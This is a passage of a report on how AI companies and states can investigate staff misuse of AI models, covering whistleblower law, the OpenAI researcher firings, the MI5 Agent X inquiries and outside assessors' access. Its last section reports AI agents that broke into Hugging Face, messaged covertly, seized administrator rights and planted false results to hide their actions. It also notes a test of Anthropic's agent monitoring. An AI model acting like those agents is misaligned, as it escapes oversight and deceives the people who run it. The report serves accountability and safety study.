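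The company could measure its catch rate by having a few trusted people stage abusive sessions without warning the reviewers, including some under an executive's account. A small number of sessions would give only a rough estimate. If the monitor flagged 18 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Real wrongdoers may also hide their purpose better than colleagues playing a part. Outsiders would learn more if the company let someone it did not employ choose the sessions and count the alerts. The closest test so far is the METR staff member's attack on Anthropic's monitoring, but that tested how well the company watches its AI agents, not its employees.

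## Receiving and protecting reports from staff

Even a monitor that reads every session can check only what the system recorded. In the invented case, the log contains an approval for a safety test and eleven minutes of work. It does not show that the executive told someone in a corridor she would find out who was talking to the press, or that the research team had no such test planned. Colleagues might know both, and might also know about a session that the system never logged. Colleagues helped to expose the Orange City police officer and one of the NSA's eavesdroppers.

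A report also makes the records much easier to search. A tip that someone used the research model last Tuesday evening for something involving a reporter might reduce a million sessions to a dozen. But colleagues see only part of what happened, and some have grudges, so an investigator should use a report to decide where to look and then rely on the records.

### Where a report can go

Suppose a research engineer sees the executive's list of likely sources and realises what it is for. He would normally tell his manager first. That is quick, and it works when one employee is acting alone, unless that employee is the manager. But if managers have tacitly approved the misuse, his own manager may be one of them.

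Managers may also dismiss a warning simply because they have a deadline to meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from twenty House Democrats to OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, it says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The employees were not accusing anyone of misusing a model, but managers could dismiss a report about a colleague for the same reason.

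An internal channel, such as a hotline run by the compliance team, lets an engineer report misuse without going through their manager. Its weakness is that someone in the company still reads the reports, so a complaint about an executive might reach the head of security.

The board can dismiss a chief executive, but directors get most of their information from management, and it can be risky for staff to go to them. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his account that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

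A regulator is the first recipient outside the company's control. It still needs authority over the reported conduct, and an office that deals with catastrophic AI risks may have no authority over the use of AI to compile a file on one journalist. When a state body is suspected of misuse, the regulator may answer to the same leaders as that body, so staff may have to go to an inspector general or the legislature, as Daniel Berulis did over the labour board's missing logs.

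The press can act when every official channel is compromised, but journalists cannot order anyone to hand over logs. Staff who fear breaching their contracts may also say too little to be useful. In an open letter in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind blamed confidentiality agreements for their silence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that the signatories offered few details.

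| Channel | Employee acting alone | Managers tacitly approve | Leadership or state body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Works, unless the manager is the culprit | Fails if the manager knew | Fails |
| Internal channel | Works | Works if the people who run it answer to someone outside that chain of command | Fails, unless reports bypass the leadership |
| Board | Works, but is rarely needed | Works if directors see the report itself | Works only with independent directors, and many state bodies have no board |
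| Regulator | Works if the conduct is within its remit | Same | Works for a company, but may fail for a state body |
| Press | Can expose the case, at a cost to privacy | Can force managers to act | Often the last resort, with the least legal protection |

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a newspaper or an outside safety group.

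Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. On paper, this exception deals with the problem of the head of security.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This burden on the company matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product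 launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider cannot tell which account is true.

SB 53 would not help the engineer, because a file on a journalist is not a catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, might help him. It protects employees in any job who tell the government or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so he would need grounds to think that the executive had broken privacy law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this leaves a gap for people like the 2024 signatories, who were worried about dangers that were not yet illegal.

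The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states apply through their own laws, covers more people, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It already covered breaches of data-protection law, which would probably include the executive's search of customer conversations. The employer must prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. The directive also protects disclosure to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It does not override national rules on classified information.

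The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and exchange messages with the office afterwards. An engineer in San Francisco could send it a report, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment protection against an American employer.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI companies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the main proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to public safety.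 Claimants would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers no financial reward. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the existing protection. It would set federal safety rules for the most powerful models, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan. California's law, SB 53, contains whistleblower rules, and whether they survive largely depends on the bill's final wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is now rewriting the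 bill to displace only weaker state laws. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would override most of what the three state laws do, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

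The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI's security team interviewed several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of them had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, on 1 October, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

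OpenAI told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company later referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not claim to have told the researchers what this breach was.

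The researchers dispute all of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, made public. They deny leaking to The Information, and say the article undermined their own attempts to get companies to keep chains of thought readable. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on Signal as well as on OpenAI's internal chat system. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that the company was still writing the relevant policies at the time.
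- Balesni was promoting an agreement between companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work, and says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. She says OpenAI gave repeated access to the mailbox as the reason for firing her, but the spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

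Wang's dismissal is therefore the hardest to explain from public information. Nobody has said what information the three supposedly mishandled or whether anyone received it, and the source of the leak is unknown. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to reporters. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

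### Protecting secrets or discouraging disclosure

OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak, because the design of a leading model is among the company's most valuable secrets and rivals could copy it. Anthropic, which has promised METR "employee-like access", also tells its staff not to share model architectures. Self-deleting messages destroy evidence, including evidence that might have cleared the sender, though Korbak calls them a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. thezvi accepts that there can be legal and ethical reasons not to publish the grounds for a dismissal.

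The case for the other reading rests mainly on when OpenAI fired the three researchers and who they were. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that promised outside evaluation. Balesni says he was told that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning those who remain: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

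Both readings could be right. Even if OpenAI has conclusive evidence, its staff have not seen it. They know only that three people who worked with outsiders or campaigned for caution lost their jobs, so they may decide to keep quiet. To avoid this, a company could let an outside reviewer examine the evidence and say which rule each person had broken and whether that rule existed at the time, without revealing the secret itself.

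SB 53 might not have helped the three even if they had passed on a warning about a serious danger, because it does not list Redwood or METR as recipients. The three say in their defence that they disclosed nothing confidential.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply seems to have become public. In mid-November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SB 53 lists the attorney general among those who can receive reports, so an employee with evidence can now take it to an office that is already suing OpenAI, though over AI agents rather than misuse by staff.

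### Hiding a source from the company that holds the logs

An operator can search its own systems to find out who spoke, since it can see who opened a document and who messaged whom. The executive's ranking of likely sources was a search of this kind. The Signal chats at OpenAI show that using a personal phone may not keep a conversation private.

An investigator can expose a source by making too specific a request. Suppose 40 people can use the helpful-only model and four of them have seen the list of names. If the investigator asks for the session that began at 21:04, the executive will guess that one of those four talked. A request for every session on that model over three months reveals much less. If an outside reviewer already receives all senior staff sessions routinely, the investigator doesn't need to request them.

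The engineer should also avoid gathering proof himself. If reading the log creates an entry, as it should, checking his suspicion would put his name beside the executive's session. He is safer reporting what he saw and leaving the log to the investigator, who can check it against the fingerprints held outside the company. Access to the record of who read the log needs the same protection, since the company could otherwise use that record to find him.

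Companies still need to investigate real leaks, and the theft of model weights is an emergency. A reasonable compromise would let the security team preserve messages immediately, but require independent authorisation before it read them or asked for anyone's phone. The approver would check whether the suspected leak was a protected report.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors limit how one of them, Apollo Research, can receive and publish information from staff. If employees who are not pre-approved contact Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless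 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These terms may be tolerable for Apollo's task of finding out whether models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But someone who wanted to report an executive in confidence could not safely go to Apollo first.

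Keeping a witness anonymous can be unfair to the accused, who cannot challenge someone whose name they do not know. Good records reduce the problem. If the log shows that the executive's session searched the customer database, the investigator can base the finding on the log, and the executive does not need to know who prompted the investigation. When logs are missing, the investigator may have little except testimony, and the witness may have to give up anonymity to be believed. In the labour board case, where logs were missing, Berulis signed his declaration in his own name.

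## Appointing the investigator

Suppose the engineer reports what he saw, and his report reaches the chief executive. By the next morning the company could hire a well-known law firm and announce an independent investigation. The announcement might be sincere, but the word "independent" tells an outsider very little, because companies and governments use it for almost any inquiry that the suspects do not run themselves. Four questions are more informative:

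- Who appoints the investigator, pays them and can dismiss them?
- Who writes the terms of reference, the document that sets which events, people and questions the inquiry covers?
- Who controls access to the records and the witnesses?
- Who decides whether the findings come out, and in what form?

Somebody always has to pay the investigator, so payment alone does not disqualify one. But a payer who dislikes where the inquiry is heading can cut off the money or give the next job to a more lenient investigator. Narrow terms of reference can do as much damage. If the terms in the executive's case covered only whether the access controls worked that evening, an honest investigator could fulfil them without ever asking who wanted the list of names.

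Control of access can cause a dispute, as it did when Senate staff had to read the CIA's files on computers the agency provided. If only the company's leaders read the findings, they can ignore the ones they dislike.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, has spent thirty years working out how a state should investigate itself. *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three IRA members whom British soldiers had shot dead in Gibraltar. The court reasoned that a ban on unlawful killing would mean little in practice if states did not have to investigate killings by their own agents.

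The court gave its fullest list of requirements in *Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001). A police officer in Belfast had shot dead an unarmed man, Pearse Jordan, and officers from the same force investigated. The court said the authorities must act without waiting for the family to complain. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, in the chain of command and in practice. The inquiry must be able to establish whether the force was justified and to identify and punish those responsible. It must also be prompt, allow enough public scrutiny to hold people to account, and involve the next of kin. A police complaints body had supervised the Jordan investigation, but the court did not think supervision could make up for the investigators' ties to the suspects.

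In *Ramsahai v Netherlands* (2007), an Amsterdam police officer had shot a man, and his own force carried out essential parts of the investigation for fifteen and a half hours before outside detectives took over. The court found a violation. It accepted that local police may have to secure the scene to save evidence, but saw no reason for them to have done more. By the same reasoning, an AI company's security team should limit its first response to securing the records and leave the interviews and interpretation to someone else.

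Who decides to start an inquiry also affects its independence. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), about the deaths of Iraqi civilians in Basra, the commanding officer of the unit involved generally decided whether to call in the military detectives. The court held that the detectives were not independent enough. But it does not require complete independence. In *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v Turkey* (2015), about the death of a conscript, it looked at whether the investigators' ties had compromised that inquiry, and found no violation.

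Most of these judgments concern deaths and ill-treatment. The closest to the invented case is *Khadija Ismayilova v Azerbaijan* (2019), in which somebody hid cameras in an investigative journalist's home and tried to blackmail her with the footage. Although she had not proved that officials planted the cameras, the court found that Azerbaijan had breached her right to private life, mainly because its investigation was slow and badly flawed.

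The Convention binds states, not companies, and it does not apply in the United States. An AI company could still adopt the court's standard voluntarily, and would then have to tell the journalist about the file and let him give evidence. The four questions alone would not require either step.

### How two inquiries cleared MI5

In 2022 the British government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming an MI5 informant, Agent X. The BBC alleged that he had abused two women and had tried to terrorise one of them, Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. A senior MI5 officer swore that the service had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that X was an agent. In fact MI5's head of communications, whom the courts call Officer 2, had told the reporter Daniel De Simone that X was an agent, and De Simone had a recording. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain,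 2025) describes how the false evidence misled the High Court in two sets of proceedings, as well as the tribunal hearing Beth's claim.

Security-cleared lawyers had asked early on for MI5's notes of the calls. MI5 replied that it had none, and that its staff would have recorded any departure from the policy. The judges thought the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated the lack of a log entry as proof that nobody had run a session.

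The BBC played the recording to MI5's lawyers in December 2024, and two inquiries followed. One was an internal disciplinary investigation, and Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal department, ran the other. The Home Secretary and the head of MI5 appointed him, and he reported to them. By April 2025 both inquiries had concluded that nobody at MI5 had deliberately misled the court.

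In July 2025 the judges refused to rely on either investigation. Neither team had asked De Simone for his account, although MI5 had no notes and Officer 2 said he could not remember the calls. De Simone had evidence of nine calls, some lasting 40 minutes or longer, in which Officer 2 had also broken the policy in relation to five other people. The terms of reference told Jones to establish the facts but not to "make findings about why specific individuals did or did not do certain things". The judges could not see how he could establish the facts without making such findings.

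Both teams considered De Simone's material later, and the judges accepted that they did so in good faith. But the investigators had already reported their conclusions by then, and the judges thought they would inevitably find it hard to reconsider those conclusions fairly. MI5 had also given the court a public version of Jones's report that omitted an important fact: the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees MI5's surveillance, had at one stage concluded that MI5 had broken its policy.

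The judges recommended a new inquiry under that commissioner, and the Prime Minister ordered one in September 2025. Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led it. His position was stronger than Jones's because removing a commissioner before the end of a term normally requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. IPCO (2025) announced that the head of MI5 had promised the team access to legally privileged material, which an organisation can normally withhold. Goldring's team asked for many documents that the court had not seen and interviewed 36 people in about five weeks, including government lawyers and BBC staff. It also invited every current MI5 employee to come forward. In IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025), the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, called it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up after four years.

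Goldring reached very different conclusions, which IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises. Goldring found that Officer 2 had known throughout that he had broken the policy and failed to report it, and that others at MI5 also knew but allowed a false account to persist. IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?* quotes Goldring's finding that Officer 2 "repeatedly told lies". Jones had reasoned that Officer 2 had nothing to gain by lying, because MI5 had authorised him to confirm X's status. Goldring found that MI5 had never obtained proper authorisation, which may explain why Officer 2 had something to hide.

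Goldring's inquiry examined the same events as the two earlier ones but reached different conclusions, which is good evidence that terms and access matter. This does not show how much of the difference came from independence, because Goldring also had De Simone's material from the start and a judgment listing his predecessors' mistakes.

His inquiry was not fully independent either. The government paid for it, and Leveson wrote that he had "limited control" over some of the steps before publication. His office also had reasons to blame MI5 and go easy on itself. Its inspectors had found evidence of the breach in 2022, but the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that the office rewrote its report after MI5 gave it false information. JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence* reports that MI5 has since accepted Goldring's findings "without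 reservation", which makes it less likely that he was too harsh on the service. In November 2026 the High Court decided not to bring contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers, but left the police free to pursue criminal charges.

### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the four questions to seven kinds of investigator. The answers vary between countries and companies, so they describe the usual arrangement.

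| Investigator | Appointment, pay and dismissal | Terms of reference | Access | Publication | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, with company money | The board approves them | Broad in principle | The board decides | An employee acting alone |
| Board committee | The board, with company money | The committee | Can order managers to cooperate | The committee or full board | Tacit approval by managers |
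| Law firm | Whoever hires it | The client | What the client provides | The client decides | An employee acting alone, or tacit approval if independent directors hire it |
| Outside evaluator | The company invites it; the company or a charity pays | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation | Technical help to another investigator |
| Inspector general | The president or agency head; Congress provides the money | Mostly the inspector general | A legal right to the agency's records | Mostly the inspector general, except for secrets | Misuse inside a US agency, below the top |
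| Regulator | The government; public money | The regulator, within the law | Legal powers, within its remit | Mostly the regulator | A company's leadership |
| Judge | The government or a court; public money | Often a minister | Legal powers, if the government grants them | Often the government | A state body, or a company's leadership |

Schuett (2023) accepts in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture even an audit team that reports to the board. Such a team also normally judges whether controls are effective, not whether a particular person lied. Gomez and colleagues consider outsourcing some or all of the work, which may make the team more independent but exposes more secrets to outsiders. An audit team is a good choice for investigating an engineer and for checking whether the security department's account of a case is complete.

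A committee of directors can investigate managers if its members had no part in the events and can hire their own advisers. It is a poor choice if the chief executive picked most of its members. An outside evaluator such as METR can tell whether a session was really a safety test, but it cannot compel witnesses to cooperate.

Inspectors general have stronger legal rights, but they depend on presidents tolerating them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors. This weakens the case for using an inspector general when the suspect is close to the president.

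Appointing a judge doesn't guarantee an independent inquiry, because the judge may not control it. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the law used for the inquiry into the Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers, lets a minister set the terms of reference, restrict what the public sees and end the inquiry early. When the law was still a bill, the Canadian judge Peter Cory, who had examined a murder in Belfast for the British government, said he would advise Canadian judges to refuse an appointment under it. If a minister's own department is under suspicion, it would be better to appoint a judge whose terms parliament has approved than one whose terms the minister sets.

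### Why nobody may ever see a law firm's findings

A company in trouble usually appoints a law firm. The firm employs experienced interviewers, can start at once and keeps secrets. Legal privilege also lets the company withhold confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice from courts, regulators and opponents.

In the leading US case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company suspected that its foreign subsidiaries had bribed officials. Its chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege protected the answers because employees were giving the company's lawyers information they needed to advise the company. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so the authorities could still question the managers directly. English law can also protect such work. In 2018 the Court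 of Appeal let the mining company ENRC withhold its lawyers' interview notes from the Serious Fraud Office, largely because the company had reason to expect a prosecution.

The privilege belongs to the company, not to the person the lawyers interview. American lawyers therefore begin these interviews by warning employees that the lawyers represent the company, which may later hand over what the employee says. If the engineer told the lawyers about the executive's list, her colleagues in management might decide whether anyone outside the company heard about it. The lawyers generally could not tell a regulator. The American Bar Association's model rules let a company's lawyers reveal confidences in some extreme cases when its leaders refuse to stop a clear breach of the law, but this exception does not cover lawyers the company hired to investigate the breach.

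The executive's session log would not become privileged just because the company sent it to a lawyer, and privilege does not protect conversations intended to further a crime. But an outsider would still have to know that the log existed and have the power to demand it.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep investigation reports secret. Most American courts hold that a company that shows a privileged report to one government agency can no longer withhold it from people who are suing the company. This encourages companies to ask for an oral briefing instead of a written report. To avoid this, directors can commission a factual report for publication and separate, private legal advice at the outset. They can also agree that the investigating firm may say publicly if they dismiss it or change its conclusions.

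### OpenAI's review of Sam Altman's removal

OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Directors who joined under the deal that brought him back then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

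The review finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. The directors then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat on the board. Fortune (2024) reports that the company published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the old board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety, finances or statements to investors, and did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

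In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded rival companies. The magazine called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew's summary of the investigation adds that the WilmerHale review never produced a written report.

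A month later the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts between his private investments and his job. It understood that the new board had set up an audit committee to examine such conflicts, but said that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details.

WilmerHale may still have reached the right conclusion. People who now compete with Altman wrote some of the memos, and the lawyers may have read them and found them unconvincing. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to avoid writing things down, since Elon Musk had sued the company about a week before the review ended. But without a report, nobody can check whether the firm examined a particular allegation, or compare its findings with the company's summary of them. A later board would have to rely on any notes the lawyers kept and on the memories of the people they briefed.

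The review concerned a dismissal, not the misuse of a model, but an AI company could handle the executive's case the same way. A firm could read every log entry and brief two directors, and the company could then announce that it had full confidence in the executive.

### The US centre that tests AI models

A government body could avoid some of these problems if politicians don't interfere with it. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. It does not investigate people, but a regulator or inspector general looking into misuse of a helpful-only model might well need its experts.

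In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order.

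The Information reported in October that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

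There is a reasonable case for the change. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre was never independent of the government, since it sits inside a department whose secretary answers to the president.

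Even so, the centre does badly on the questions about dismissal and publication. The White House removed its director, and officials stopped its reports. An informal reporting line makes the centre harder for outsiders to assess, because there may be no written order showing who asked for a test or objected to a result.

The centre might still be useful in a case like the executive's, where the White House would probably have no reason to protect her. It would be a bad choice if the suspect were a White House official using a model on a government network, because the experts reading the logs would answer to the suspect's colleagues. Private evaluators would not have that conflict, but they would need permission to see the logs.

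## Agreeing access for outside assessors

Private evaluators such as METR read an AI company's logs under an agreement with the company, and the two sides usually settle the terms before the evaluators know what the logs contain. Even an honest and capable team can miss misuse if the agreement keeps it away from the relevant files or people.

Most of the recent arguments about access agreements concern embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory with access to some of its internal systems. AI companies began admitting them in 2026, mainly to study how models behave. If a company invited outsiders to investigate an employee, the inquiry would need the same kinds of terms.

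### Weak and strong terms

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few days, agreed in advance | Until the assessors say they have finished, or permanently |
| Systems and documents | The company picks files and hands over copies | The assessors search the systems themselves, and the company gives reasons for any refusal |
| Interviews | The company chooses who speaks | The assessors choose, and talk to people in private |
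| Publication | The company must approve the report | The assessors publish without approval and list what the company refused to show them |
| Redaction | The company can remove anything that is not already public | The company can remove only specified kinds of information, and the assessors can object in public |
| Payment | The company pays, and decides whether to hire the same assessors again | The money comes from elsewhere, or through a fund the company does not control |

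In the executive's case, weak terms could easily produce an accurate but useless report. Suppose the company invites two assessors for three days to check its controls on helpful-only models. It gives them an exported copy of the approvals and session times, and introduces them to the head of security. They find that the executive's session had an approval for a safety test and that her access ended on time, so they report that the controls worked. If they had been free to talk to the research team, they might have learned that nobody had planned a test.

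The terms of access also depend on one another. A right to publish without approval is much less useful if the company chose the documents, and access to every system does not help a team of three with only two days to review the material. Assessors who take no money from the company may still be less independent if they want it to invite them back.

Companies have sound reasons to want some limits on access. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, accept that assessors working on site will probably come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising assessors, restricting what they can take away, vetting them, and making them wait before taking certain other jobs. Vetting is a fair precaution, but a company with the power to reject individual assessors could use that power to exclude sceptical ones.

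Trade secrets are a bigger problem when assessors study how a company trained a model than when they study what an employee did with it. A record of who asked a model for what, and when, rarely reveals how the model was built, but it may reveal a good deal about customers and colleagues. An agreement for a staff inquiry should therefore say more about personal data than existing agreements say about model design.

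### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI admitted outside investigators to examine the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, which had hired Greenblatt for the inquiry. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days in early August and another two in mid-August.

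The extra days improved the report. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out in a draft that the material was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. On that visit the investigators also discovered that "PHASEONE" was what an agent called itself, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought.

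Besides the transcripts, the assessors had a copy of the message board through which the agents had secretly communicated. Its 1.2 million entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. To check the company's selection of transcripts, the assessors took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. An investigator of staff misuse could run a similar check, for example by checking whether sessions in a cloud supplier's billing records appear in the company's export.

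The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free credits and produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was.

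About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model that the investigators used to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Similarly, an outside team investigating an executive should not rely on a model whose instructions she or her staff could have edited.

The records were also open to doubt. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false results that agents had planted while experimenting with ways to disguise their actions. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but could not rule it out. If a digital fingerprint of the board had been stored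 outside the company during the attack, they could have checked whether any entries had changed since then.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, which does allow it to accept free credits.

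The investigators also admit to a non-financial conflict of interest. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An assessor who needs the company's goodwill for future access has a reason to be lenient, even with a strong right to publish.

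The agreement mostly limited the questions the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators answered seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions they had and how they behaved. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation was out of scope.

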